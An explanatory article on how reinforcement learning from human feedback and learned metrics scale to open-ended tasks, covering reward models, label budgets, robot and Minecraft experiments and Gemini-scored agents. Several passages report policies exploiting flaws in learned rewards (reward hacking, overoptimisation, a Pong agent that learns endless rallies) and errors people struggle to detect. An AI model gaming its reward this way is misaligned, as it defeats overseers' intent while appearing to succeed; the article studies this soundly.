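# Scalability of reinforcement learning from human feedback and of learned metrics in open-ended tasks

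## What is being compared, and what would scaling mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on tasks that have no formula for success. People compare examples of the system's behaviour, a second network learns to predict their choices, and training then pushes the system towards behaviour that the second network scores highly. OpenAI made the method famous by training ChatGPT with it. In a related group of methods, researchers build a measure of what is good, different or interesting, either from a limited batch of human answers or from a model already trained on large amounts of general data, and then search for things that score well on it. Both approaches are meant to get a lot of training out of a little human attention. The question of scalability is whether they can still do so as tasks grow longer and more open-ended, though people use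 the word in several senses.

### Rewards that nobody can write down

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It observes its situation, acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. It chooses actions using a policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability in every situation. The resulting sequence of situations and actions is called a trajectory. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses a thermostat as an example. The situation is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy starts by switching the heater on and off at random and, over many episodes, learns to heat the room when it is cold.

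The thermostat's reward fits in one line. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which set the pattern for most later work, gives a harder example, a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of what the robot's sensors register, such as pixels, joint angles and perhaps the heat of the pan, and nobody knows how to write "nicely scrambled" in those terms. An approximate formula might reward a broken egg, moving contents and a hot pan, but a policy that maximises it may well end up stirring eggshell in a hot pan. Most people, however, can tell a good scrambled egg from a bad one at a glance.

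Much of what people ask of language models is like the egg. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give as a typical request a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. No test settles whether the story is good, and thousands of quite different stories would do. A task of this sort, with no fixed success test and many acceptable results, some of them unforeseen, is an open-ended task. (For language models the vocabulary shrinks a little. The prompt is the situation, the whole reply usually counts as one action, and a trajectory is then just a prompt and its reply.)

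### Putting a model in the judge's place

Christiano and colleagues call it "prohibitively expensive" to have a person watch the agent and assign every reward, because reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Human scoring would also be impractical for training language models at scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a training run of 10,400 steps with 512 outputs to score at each, or about 5.3 million outputs. A program could score them because the tasks were mathematics, coding and logic problems with checkable answers, but open-ended tasks have no such program. At one minute per output, a low estimate when an output may run to tens of thousands of words, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 44 years to score that many.

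RLHF therefore collects human judgments on a small sample and trains a network, the reward model, on them. The reward model then scores everything else. In the 2017 experiments, on Atari games and simulated robots, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. To train OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues had people rank replies to about 33,000 prompts. The reward model then scored 256,000 practice episodes without human input.

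People give feedback by comparing because comparing is easy. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains their contractors could compare two clips more easily than give one an absolute score, and that the comparisons were just as useful. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, add that choosing the better of two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Sometimes people can't demonstrate the task at all, as with a many-jointed robot whose body is nothing like ours. All of this assumes that people can recognize good work.

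### From comparisons to scores

A comparison contains no numbers, so the reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every output a hidden score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB)).

Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72. Dividing 7.39 by their sum, 10.11, gives 0.73, so a person should pick A about 73% of the time. Only the gap between the rewards matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, two gives 88%, and three gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

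Training uses the formula to infer the unknown scores from people's known answers. It adjusts the network to make those answers as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the person's choice. With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so surprising answers move the scores more than expected ones. Where people compare video clips, a clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards at each moment in it, which lets the network learn rewards for single steps from comparisons of whole clips.

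The formula's zero point is arbitrary, so a high score means only that an output is better than the alternatives. Lambert points out that a label can be sound even when every reply in the comparison is wrong. The formula also assumes that a single number per output explains everyone's choices, which in Lambert's words "compresses a multi-dimensional reward landscape into a single scalar function". People make mistakes even when the choice is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

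A reward model's judgements can also differ from those of the people it replaces. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward model without improving, and as a precaution developers usually penalise the policy for straying too far from the model that training started with. In the last stage of training R1, DeepSeek-AI used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking, meaning high scores for behaviour that nobody wanted. Past some point, raising a learned score lowers the quality it is meant to measure, an effect called overoptimisation.

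### What the methods learn, and who judges

A reward model puts every output on one scale from worse to better. In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead asked people which of two items is more like a third. They used the answers to fit a diversity metric, which places solutions in a space where distance represents difference. Their search method, a type of quality diversity (QD) search, divides this space into cells and keeps the best solution it finds in each.

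With the bear story, a preference label records which of two drafts is better. A similarity judgement might record that the draft with a lonely bear is closer to the one with an elderly bear than to the one where the seal turns out to be a detective. RLHF usually pushes towards the highest-scoring story, while QD collects many stories, each the best of its kind. Choosing the best of each kind still requires a measure of quality, which similarity judgements do not provide. A diversity metric therefore does not replace a reward model, and anyone comparing RLHF with QD has to state where the QD search got its quality score.

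The methods also differ in where the judgments come from. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between rewards that come from people and rewards that come from pretrained models. Methods that rely on people also differ in when they collect the judgments, either throughout training or in a batch beforehand.

| Who judges | One scale of better and worse | A space of differences |
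|---|---|---|
| People, during training | Christiano and colleagues: contractors compare clips while the agent learns | Ding and colleagues, full method: new questions as the search finds new solutions |
| People, once beforehand | Ouyang and colleagues, for the most part: rankings of replies from the model before reinforcement learning | Ding and colleagues, simpler version: questions about randomly generated solutions only |
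| A pretrained model | *DeepSeek-R1*: an earlier DeepSeek model judges pairs of replies | Ding and colleagues allow for it: an AI system can answer the same similarity question |

Timing matters in both columns because randomly generated solutions are mostly poor, and a measure fitted to poor solutions may describe good ones badly. Christiano and colleagues report that collecting new comparisons during training kept the agent from exploiting flaws in the learned reward.

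The two technologies in the table overlap, because RLHF's reward model is itself a learned metric, meaning a measure fitted to data rather than a formula written by hand. Gehrmann (2025) argues this at length in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*. Evaluation metrics and reward models both take in generated content and return a score for its quality. Developers use the metric to monitor a system and the reward model to train one, but the same network can do both jobs. For example, researchers introduced a text metric called BLEURT for evaluation and later tried it as a reward. Gehrmann also ran CometKiwi, a small three-year-old translation metric, on the hard part of a benchmark for reward models. Translating from English into Chinese, it identified the better of two translations 86% of the time, against 80% for OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o. From Chinese into English it did much worse,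 at 59% against 77%. A narrow metric can therefore beat a general judge on some of the tasks it was built for, but not all of them.

Ding and colleagues describe fitting a diversity metric as similar to learning a reward model. The methods differ in degree, according to how many dimensions the measure has, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how often people update it and how strongly the search optimises for it. All of them are subject to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Gehrmann's version is that a learned score may track human preferences well on ordinary inputs but diverge from them on rare ones. Strong optimisation tends to find those rare inputs.

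### Three meanings of "scale"

Someone who claims that RLHF scales, or that it doesn't, may have any of three things in mind.

Scaling can mean handling **harder and longer tasks**. Christiano and colleagues used it in this sense when they wrote about scaling up human feedback. The earlier work they built on handled continuous problems with four degrees of freedom and hand-designed features. They moved to simulated bodies with dozens of degrees of freedom and Atari games with no hand-designed features, but their contractors judged clips only one or two seconds long. When an agent spends a day on a software project, its judge has far more to review, and it is seldom clear which parts of the work deserve credit for the result. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that step-by-step supervision has worked best in mathematics, where each step has a checkable answer, and that open-ended agent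 work often has no such labels.

Scaling can also mean **continued gains from more labels**, or how much performance on a fixed task improves with, say, another ten thousand human judgements. This is related to label efficiency, the performance reached with a given number of judgements, but is not the same. One method might do well with 500 labels and be no better with 50,000, while another does poorly with 500 but keeps improving as labels are added. Comparing the two methods at only one number of labels would not show this difference.

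The last is **outputs that people can no longer judge well**. Researchers discuss this as "scalable oversight", a term that has had two meanings, both described in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues used it to mean making effective use of limited human oversight. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues used it to mean supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. A label-efficient method helps directly with the first problem, but needing fewer labels doesn't help people judge work that is beyond their ability. The later meaning seems to be replacing the earlier one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) attributes it to the 2016 paper, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the field as research into how less capable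 systems might oversee more capable ones.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that human supervision fails when an agent works faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise. Hiring more reviewers can fix the first problem, up to a point. The second undermines the assumption that people can recognise good work, and Gehrmann cites evidence that reinforcement learning may produce errors that people find increasingly hard to detect. Similarity judgements do not obviously solve this. A person who cannot tell which of two proofs is valid can still say which one resembles a third, but the resemblance may be only in the layout.

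### Three measures of cost

The amount of feedback can be measured in judgements, human hours or money, and these can grow at very different rates. Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as the closest earlier work but used less than ten times the human time, because they showed people short clips instead of whole trajectories. Their contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average question, so 700 answers took less than an hour.

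A label count can also overstate how much independent judgment a dataset contains, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how people produced the labels. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine replies at once, which yields between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per ranking. Comparisons from the same ranking are not independent, and when the team shuffled them together as separate data points, the reward model overfitted after a single pass over the data.

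The cost of human labelling depends on who does it. A physician costs more than a contractor watching game clips, and Lambert treats a preference-data contract of about $500,000 as a small one. A pretrained judge brings the human hours for labelling close to zero, but the labels still aren't free. DeepSeek-AI fitted its helpfulness reward model to 66,000 pairs and queried the judging model four times about each, for a total of at least 264,000 model judgements. Preference labels and similarity judgements also answer different questions, so using 200 similarity judgements instead of 1,000 preference labels is not a fivefold saving. The 200 also leaves out whatever work went into getting the quality score that a QD search needs.

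## How much human feedback do games and simulated robots need?

Games and simulated robots are convenient for testing RLHF because they have a reward formula. Researchers can hide the formula from the agent, train it on human comparisons alone, and use the hidden reward to check how well it learned. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 for eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and the labelling took people 30 minutes to five hours per task. Other researchers have since needed far fewer labels, often because they gave the system more knowledge to start with.

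### Learning from one-second clips

The 2017 system trains the agent, collects human comparisons and fits the reward model at the same time. It sends a person pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, and the person picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". The agent keeps training while the person decides, and switches to the updated reward model once that model is ready.

The team found that people need a while to understand even a very short clip, but that judging time for longer clips grows roughly in proportion to their length. They tried to pick the shortest length for which this held, and settled on one to two seconds. Single frames would have been slightly quicker to compare, but the system would have needed many more comparisons to learn as much.

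The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, each fitted to a different random sample of the answers, and the agent trains on the average of their outputs. The system also uses the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show people. It draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and selects those on which the networks' predictions differ most, since an answer about a pair with similar predictions would probably add little information. On some tasks, however, the agent learned better from randomly chosen pairs.

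The environments could also have revealed the task, since an Atari game displays its score and the standard robot simulations end an episode when the robot falls over. The team blacked out the scores and removed the early endings so that the agent could learn what to do only from the comparisons. Contractors got a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and those who labelled Atari clips were told to play the game for five minutes first.

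### What the labels achieved

With 700 human labels per task, the agent nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight robot tasks, which included making a one-legged robot hop and a four-legged one walk. The team also repeated the training with simulated feedback, in which a program always preferred the clip with more true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. The exception was the four-legged robot, where human labels did better, apparently because the instruction to prefer a robot that was standing upright was a useful hint.

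With 1,400 simulated labels, the agent did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it rewards behaviour that usually leads to reward later. The comparison between human and simulated labels is rough, because each human result comes from a single run while the simulated results are averages of five, and one author labelled two of the eight tasks.

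Atari was harder, and results varied widely across games. The team collected 5,500 human labels per game. With 3,300 simulated labels, which contain no mistakes, the agent matched or nearly matched true-reward training on Pong and BeamRider, but no number of simulated labels tested was enough to match it on Breakout or Space Invaders. On most games, human labels worked as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels.

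In Enduro, a racing game, an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it has little reward to learn from. People gave the agent credit for any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their feedback did better than the one trained on the true reward. In Qbert, where the player hops between blocks to change their colour, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. The team suspected that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to judge.

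The team then tried behaviours that had no reward formula. The one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars from about 1,300. The team made these comparisons themselves and judged the results from videos because they had no hidden reward to check against.

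### Labels go stale

In one variation, the team gathered all the labels at the start instead of throughout training, and the results were poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same shots. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the agent maximised that part. The labels were simulated, so human error can't explain the failure. They were accurate, but they covered the behaviour of an untrained agent, which presumably wins few points to compare.

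A fixed set of labels therefore becomes outdated as the agent's behaviour changes. The main experiments allowed for this. On the robot tasks, the system collected a quarter of the comparisons before training began and the rest at a gradually falling rate. On Atari, the reward model learned from only the latest 3,000 labels, so by the end of a 5,500-label run it had dropped the first 2,500. The number of labels a task needs depends partly on how much the agent's behaviour changes as it learns. In an open-ended task, where behaviour may never stop changing, the system could need new labels indefinitely.

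### Asking better questions

Robotics researchers usually call this kind of training preference-based reinforcement learning. Many now test it on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door or pressing a button. These tasks have needed more labels than the 2017 ones. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard budget of 5,000 labels.

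PEBBLE, a method that Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel introduced in 2021, is a common point of comparison. Its agent first explores without reward, which gives people more varied behaviour to compare. Whenever the reward model changes, the system rescores the agent's past experience so the agent can keep learning from it.

PEBBLE can still waste questions on clips in which the robot hardly moves. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) chooses pairs of clips in which the arm moves a lot and in clearly different directions. It also encourages the agent to explore rarely visited places that resemble those in the labelled clips. With 250 to 1,000 labels per task, its best version averaged 97% success on six Meta-World tasks, against 53% for PEBBLE. On a door-locking task it reached nearly 100% with 250 labels, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more.

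Ni and colleagues argue that people find such clips easier to compare. However, all their labels came from a program that reads the hidden reward, for which every comparison is equally easy. The gain in their experiments must therefore come from more informative clips and better exploration. Whether people would also make fewer mistakes remains untested.

Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, come closer to testing this. They train three agents together and give two of them a bonus for behaving in ways that a separate network can tell apart, as long as they still score nearly as well as the third. People then compare clips from different agents. In experiments with a simulated judge that made no errors, PB² did about as well as QPA, a leading method that asks only about the agent's recent behaviour. When the judge answered at random on any pair whose rewards were within 10% of each other,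 PB² scored about 750 on a walking task, against 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. Variety among the agents seems to help most when judges struggle to rank clips of similar quality, as people do.

The same experiments included some very small label budgets. In a simple two-dimensional navigation task, PB² had a clear lead after four labels, but QPA had slightly overtaken it by ten. In a maze, PB² was behind at eight labels and ahead at 20. A task that an agent can learn from ten labels is very small, and results varied a lot between runs.

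Driss and colleagues also found that the networks in an ensemble tend to become very similar, which may be one reason choosing questions by disagreement has disappointed. Another is that a system can be uncertain about things that don't matter. In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) select situations that are both uncertain and likely to lead somewhere valuable. Across four tasks, labelling between 0.15% and 3.17% of the situations in a dataset was enough to reach 95% of the performance achieved by labelling all of them. In the largest maze, choosing by uncertainty alone required labelling 2.79% instead of 0.15%.

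Their percentages make the number of labels look smaller than it is, since 0.15% of a dataset of about four million entries is still around 6,000 labels. Each label was also an exact numerical reward from the simulator, which gives more information than a person's preference.

### Starting with more knowledge

A system also needs fewer labels if it starts with a rough guess at the reward. Cao and colleagues add a correction learned from preferences to such a guess. For a robot arm, the guess might be that the hand should be near the object and the object near its goal. They also tried guesses that GPT-5 wrote as code and guesses learned from 50 demonstrations.

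PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60% when the standard 5,000 labels were cut to 500 by asking five questions at a time instead of 50. With the same cut, the method that learns a correction to a hand-written or GPT-5-written guess at the reward stayed at 85% or above. The guesses alone reached at most 60% on the tasks where they were tested, so the labels also contributed to the method's success. On one task, the method reached 100% even with the sign of the guess reversed, because the learned correction undid the reversal.

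*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses as few as ten labels per task. Its method, VOTP, starts with a fixed collection of recorded robot behaviour. A video model pretrained on clips of everyday human activity turns each recording into a point in a space where similar movements lie close together. VOTP then uses optimal transport to match unlabelled clips to labelled ones, making the total distance between matched clips as small as possible. If one clip in a new pair matches those that people preferred and the other matches those they rejected, VOTP labels the first as preferred.

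This turns ten labels into thousands. The filled-in answers agreed with the hidden true reward more than 90% of the time on six of the seven datasets the team checked, and 67% of the time on the other. Policies trained on these answers averaged 92.8 on walking and hopping tasks, compared with 93.6 for policies trained on the true reward. On robot-arm tasks, their success rate averaged 67.6%, compared with 71.0%. Without the filled-in answers, training needed roughly 50 to 100 labels to match the true reward's results on the walking and hopping tasks, and about 1,000 on the arm tasks.

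VOTP largely avoids the problem of stale labels, because the agent never gathers new experience and its training keeps it close to the recorded behaviour. But the agent therefore learns part of the task from the recordings rather than from the labels. On one walking dataset, half of which came from an expert, Luu and colleagues set every reward to zero and the policy still scored 100.7, against 109.9 with the true reward. Ten labels are enough partly because somebody has already collected examples of the robot doing the task fairly well.

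### Do real people do as well as scripted ones?

Most of these results come from scripted teachers, which are programs that answer according to the hidden reward. B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark, made such programs more lifelike by adding errors. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) lists these errors as random answers, too much weight on the end of a clip, accidental mistakes, skipped questions and ties between similar clips.

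Errors like these can make training much less successful. When Cao and colleagues flipped 10% of the answers on a button-pressing task, a standard method's success rate was 16%, compared with 100% for training on the true reward. Their own method succeeded 99% of the time with a hand-written guess, but only 46% of the time when they flipped 15% of the answers. If real people made that many mistakes, small numbers of labels would be much less useful.

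A few studies have used real people, including those already described and *LEMUR* (2026), which trains one system on the conflicting preferences of two teachers. One teacher wants a simulated robot to run fast, and the other wants it to move calmly.

| Study | Who answered | Preference labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Contractors, and an author for two tasks | 700 per robot task | Close to training on the true reward |
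| Cao and colleagues | Five volunteers | 400 for opening a window | Faster learning and higher success than PEBBLE |
| Luu and colleagues | Four people from outside robotics for the arm tasks; existing human labels for the others | 10 per task | Average score of 75.5, against 78.6 with scripted teachers |
| *LEMUR* | Two of the authors | 200 each, in under 30 minutes | A set of policies that balances the two preferences |

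The gap of about three points in VOTP's average is hard to interpret because the average mixes success rates with a different kind of score. The gap also comes entirely from two walking datasets. On the other five, human labels did very slightly better than scripted ones overall. On one of the walking datasets, a reward of zero scored 100.7 and ten human labels scored 90.8, so the labels may have been worse than none, although both scores varied by seven points or more between runs.

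In the window-opening experiment, the screen showed volunteers the cumulative reward above each clip "only as a soft reference", a hint they would not have when labelling a real open-ended task. The *LEMUR* teachers knew the method and the task well, so their results show that the approach can work with human answers, but not how well ordinary users would do.

Human teachers are sometimes better than scripted ones. On one hopping dataset, Luu and colleagues had to use human labels because scripted labels failed even in large numbers. This result, like the 2017 results for the four-legged robot and Enduro, suggests that people sometimes reward useful progress that the official formula misses.

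There is less evidence from physical robots. A robot arm trained by VOTP with five human labels lifted a banana in eight of ten attempts, compared with five of ten without the filled-in answers. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats a person's corrections during training as preferences, so it needs no separate labelling sessions. It reports faster learning and less human intervention on three tasks with a real arm. Cao and colleagues also ran their policies on real arms, as did Ni and colleagues, but both groups trained them in simulation with scripted answers.

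### What the theory guarantees

Mathematicians have asked how many comparisons are enough to guarantee a good policy. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, a method of theirs needs about

κd³ / ε²

comparisons to find, with high probability, a policy within ε of the best possible value. Here d is the number of features that the reward depends on, such as speed or height. Halving the permitted shortfall ε takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features takes eight times as many.

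The remaining factor, κ, accounts for how little can be learned from a lopsided comparison. If one run is obviously better than another, people will nearly always choose it, so their choice provides almost no information about how much better it is. Under the Bradley–Terry model, κ is about 22 if the reward gap between two runs can't exceed three points, and about 150 if it can reach five. Longer tasks allow larger gaps, so κ tends to increase with task length.

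With ten features, an ε of 0.1 and a κ of 22, the formula gives 2.2 million comparisons. That is a worst-case guarantee, and practical systems need far fewer. The formula is more useful for showing how quickly the requirement can grow as tasks get more complicated.

The proof rests on strong assumptions. The reward must be a weighted sum of features that the designer already knows, people must answer as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and the reinforcement-learning algorithm must be able to find a nearly optimal policy for any reward. The first assumption rules out most open-ended tasks, where nobody can list the features of a good result in advance. The proof also assumes that people compare whole runs and don't become less reliable as the runs get longer.

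Choosing questions well also has limits. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, in the worst case, keeping losses low during training requires a number of questions proportional to the number of training rounds. Easier cases leave more room to ask fewer questions. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, with simulated labels, their question-selection method reached the best performance with significantly fewer comparisons than asking every round.

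### From seconds to hours

These results support the fairly narrow conclusion that people can teach a robot or game agent with a few hundred to a few thousand labels when a second or two of video is enough to show whether its behaviour is good. The cost of labelling was already modest in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labels for an Atari game cost about as much as the computing.

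The robot tasks were also unusually simple to judge. Their reward formulas are short polynomials in quantities such as position and speed, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler method would have been enough for those tasks alone. Learning such a formula from 700 answers is weak evidence that a model could learn what makes a good novel or a well-designed program. The backflip is better evidence because nobody had a formula for it, but everyone knows what a backflip looks like, and the agent only had to find one way of doing it.

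Many of the later reductions in feedback also depend on knowledge of the domain. Ni and colleagues' selection rule uses the position of the robot's hand, Cao and colleagues' guesses use distances to objects and goals, and VOTP needs recordings that already contain decent behaviour. A truly open-ended task would need substitutes for all of these, perhaps from a pretrained model.

Short clips are the hardest part of the method to carry over to open-ended tasks. The contractors had instructions to ignore how the agent got into a situation and judge only what happened in the clip. That works for running speed, but it already caused trouble in Qbert, and a second of footage from a long building project in Minecraft may contain nothing worth judging. Longer clips would restore the context but take more time to compare. Watching two ten-minute recordings one after the other takes 20 minutes, so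 700 comparisons would take about 233 hours, compared with less than one hour for the robot tasks.

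## Does human feedback work in open-ended game worlds?

Minecraft is a good test of human feedback on tasks where a second or two of video isn't enough to judge behavior. Players dig up and place blocks in a huge generated world with no set goal, and building something can take many minutes. Researchers have tried human feedback in Minecraft and a few similar worlds, with mixed results. In a public contest with small feedback budgets, the teams that learned from preferences did no better than plain imitation of human players. DeepMind used far more feedback in a simulated house and improved greatly on imitation, but the tasks took less than a minute and a half on average.

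### Four tasks described only in words

The contest was MineRL BASALT, which ran in 2021 and 2022. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the first round, and Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, describe the second. Teams had to build agents for four tasks:

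- find a cave
- build a beautiful waterfall and then "take a scenic picture" of it
- pen at least two animals of the same kind beside a village house
- build a new house in the style of the village

In 2022 the time limits ranged from three minutes for the cave task to 12 minutes for the house task. The organisers supplied a short English description of each task and recordings of people doing it, but no reward function.

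Human judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and either chose the better agent or called a draw. The organisers turned these judgements into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system that, like Elo, infers skill from match results. Each score is relative to the other agents in the same contest, so scores from 2021 and 2022 can't be compared.

Teams could use any method. In 2022 they could start from VPT, an OpenAI model that had learned to play Minecraft by imitating videos of human players, and from more than 600 hours of recordings of the four tasks. The organisers checked each finalist's entry by retraining it for up to four days on one graphics card, with at most ten hours of human feedback across all four tasks.

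| 2022 entry | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Two expert humans | Playing the game themselves | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | Hand-written scripts plus trained detectors | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | Copying actions from similar moments in the recordings | 0.13 |
| Organisers' baseline | Imitation | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation plus preference learning | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation plus preference learning | −0.38 |
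| Random agent | Random actions | −1.35 |

GoUp's team noticed that in all four tasks, the agent walks around, finds a suitable spot and then does the job. They trained networks to recognise caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops, using about 26,000 images they had labelled by hand. The agent used scripts for much of the rest, such as fixed sequences of actions for building a house's pillars, walls and doors.

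KAIROS had people compare videos of the agent attempting a task, fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model on top of VPT, and trained the agent on a mixture of that reward and imitation. KAIROS finished slightly behind the baseline overall, but slightly ahead at finding caves and building houses. Differences that small are probably noise, so preference learning seems to have had no visible effect.

The same team had won in 2021 with an approach similar to GoUp's, combining scripts with a classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images. Both winners used a lot of human judgement. People labelled what was in each picture, which is quicker than deciding which of two houses is better, and the designers set the goal using their knowledge of the task.

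### What ten hours of feedback can buy

Ten hours split evenly among the four tasks gives each two and a half hours. In that time, a person who watches two full-length attempts one after the other could make 25 comparisons for cave searches, 15 for waterfalls or animal pens, and six for houses. Christiano and colleagues collected 700 comparisons for each robot task by using very short clips, but clips that short would rarely show whether a house will be any good.

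The tools were also immature. KABasalt's main contribution was to make VPT work with existing reward-learning software, because their interfaces did not match. Developers also had no reward function, so it was hard to tell whether a change to an agent had helped. Shah and colleagues suspect that this put people off entering.

The 2021 round is not a better test, since none of its top teams used human feedback during training. NotYourRL, which came third, built a reward model but ran short of time and used a program to produce the labels. The program always ranked clips of human players above clips of the agent, clips of the agent above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these rankings with more than 80% accuracy on every task, but training on it brought no visible improvement, and the team left it out of the final entry. The model could presumably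 distinguish skilled players from a clumsy agent without learning much about caves or waterfalls.

BASALT shows how hard it was to get preference learning working with a few hours of feedback and the tools of 2022. It is weak evidence about what more feedback or newer agents could achieve. *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* (Dent, 2026) reports that four Gemini agents killed the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, in October 2026. Agents can clearly complete long tasks in Minecraft, although it is much easier to judge whether the dragon is dead than whether a waterfall is beautiful.

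### Marking progress in a simulated house

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team had far more feedback. Its agents, described in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), operate in a "playhouse", a simulated 3D home full of furniture and toys. A person who is also in the playhouse types requests, such as setting a cup down nearby, or asks questions about what is in the room. People make up the requests as they go, so nobody could write a reward for each one in advance.

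The team first trained an agent to imitate recordings of people playing together. People then gave this agent tasks, and raters marked where in the recordings of its attempts it made progress or a mistake. If the request was to put the orange duck on the bedroom shelf, a rater would mark picking up the duck as progress and wandering into the wrong room as a mistake.

The team chose marks because whole episodes were too different to compare. One might consist of questions about colours and another of stacking books. A mark is instead a comparison of two moments in the same episode, before and after something happened.

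The inter-temporal Bradley–Terry model turns these marks into a reward. A network assigns a utility, U, to everything that has happened in the episode up to a given moment. The model assumes the rater prefers the later of two moments if there are only progress marks between them, and the earlier one if there are only mistake marks. Training fits the utilities to these preferences with the usual Bradley–Terry formula, applied to two moments instead of two outputs. It ignores pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them, and pulls the utilities together when there are no marks between them.

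During reinforcement learning, the agent's reward at each step is the change in U, so it gets credit when it picks up the duck rather than at the end of the episode. Each mark also provides many training examples. In an episode with 100 recorded moments and one mark in the middle, 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs have the mark between them, although they all depend on one judgement.

Raters made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. At five minutes each, the episodes add up to about 30,000 hours of footage, which is about 3,000 times the feedback limit for a BASALT entry. Raters could skim, so they may have spent less time than the footage lasts. The team also created more examples of failure without more human rating, by pairing recordings with the wrong instructions.

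In live tests, people judged the resulting agent successful in 89% of interactions, about 92% of the rate for human players in the same role. It did significantly better than an agent trained by imitation alone. On a scripted test of putting one object next to another, where imitation had stopped improving, it succeeded about twice as often as the imitation agent. It also outperformed an imitation agent more than twice its size. Agents trained on hand-written rewards did well on the scripted tests those rewards covered, but badly on requests from people.

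The team then repeated the cycle for one kind of request, building towers. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) reports success rates of 28% for imitation, 57% after one round of feedback, and 72% after two, compared with 61% for human players. The first round used 55,000 episodes and the second added 66,000. This is a lot of feedback for one kind of request, but the team did not establish how performance depends on the amount of data, so a tenth as much might have worked nearly as well.

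### Letting Gemini set the tasks and score them

Few organisations can pay people to review 30,000 hours of footage. *SIMA 2*, a Google DeepMind paper from December 2025, describes a system in which Gemini models do most of this reviewing. Its agent, also called SIMA 2, is built on a small Gemini model and plays 3D games by watching the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse.

To improve in a new game, the agent practises in a loop. One Gemini model proposes a task that the agent can probably manage in its current situation. The agent tries it, and a separate Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100 against a rubric whose written criteria include finishing the task and not doing anything unnecessary. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The agent trains on its scored attempts, and the task-setting model can use the results to choose tasks that practise weak skills or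 seem interesting to learn.

Before the loop began, the team used a small set of examples to adjust the rubric prompt so that Gemini's scores would match people's preferences between attempts.

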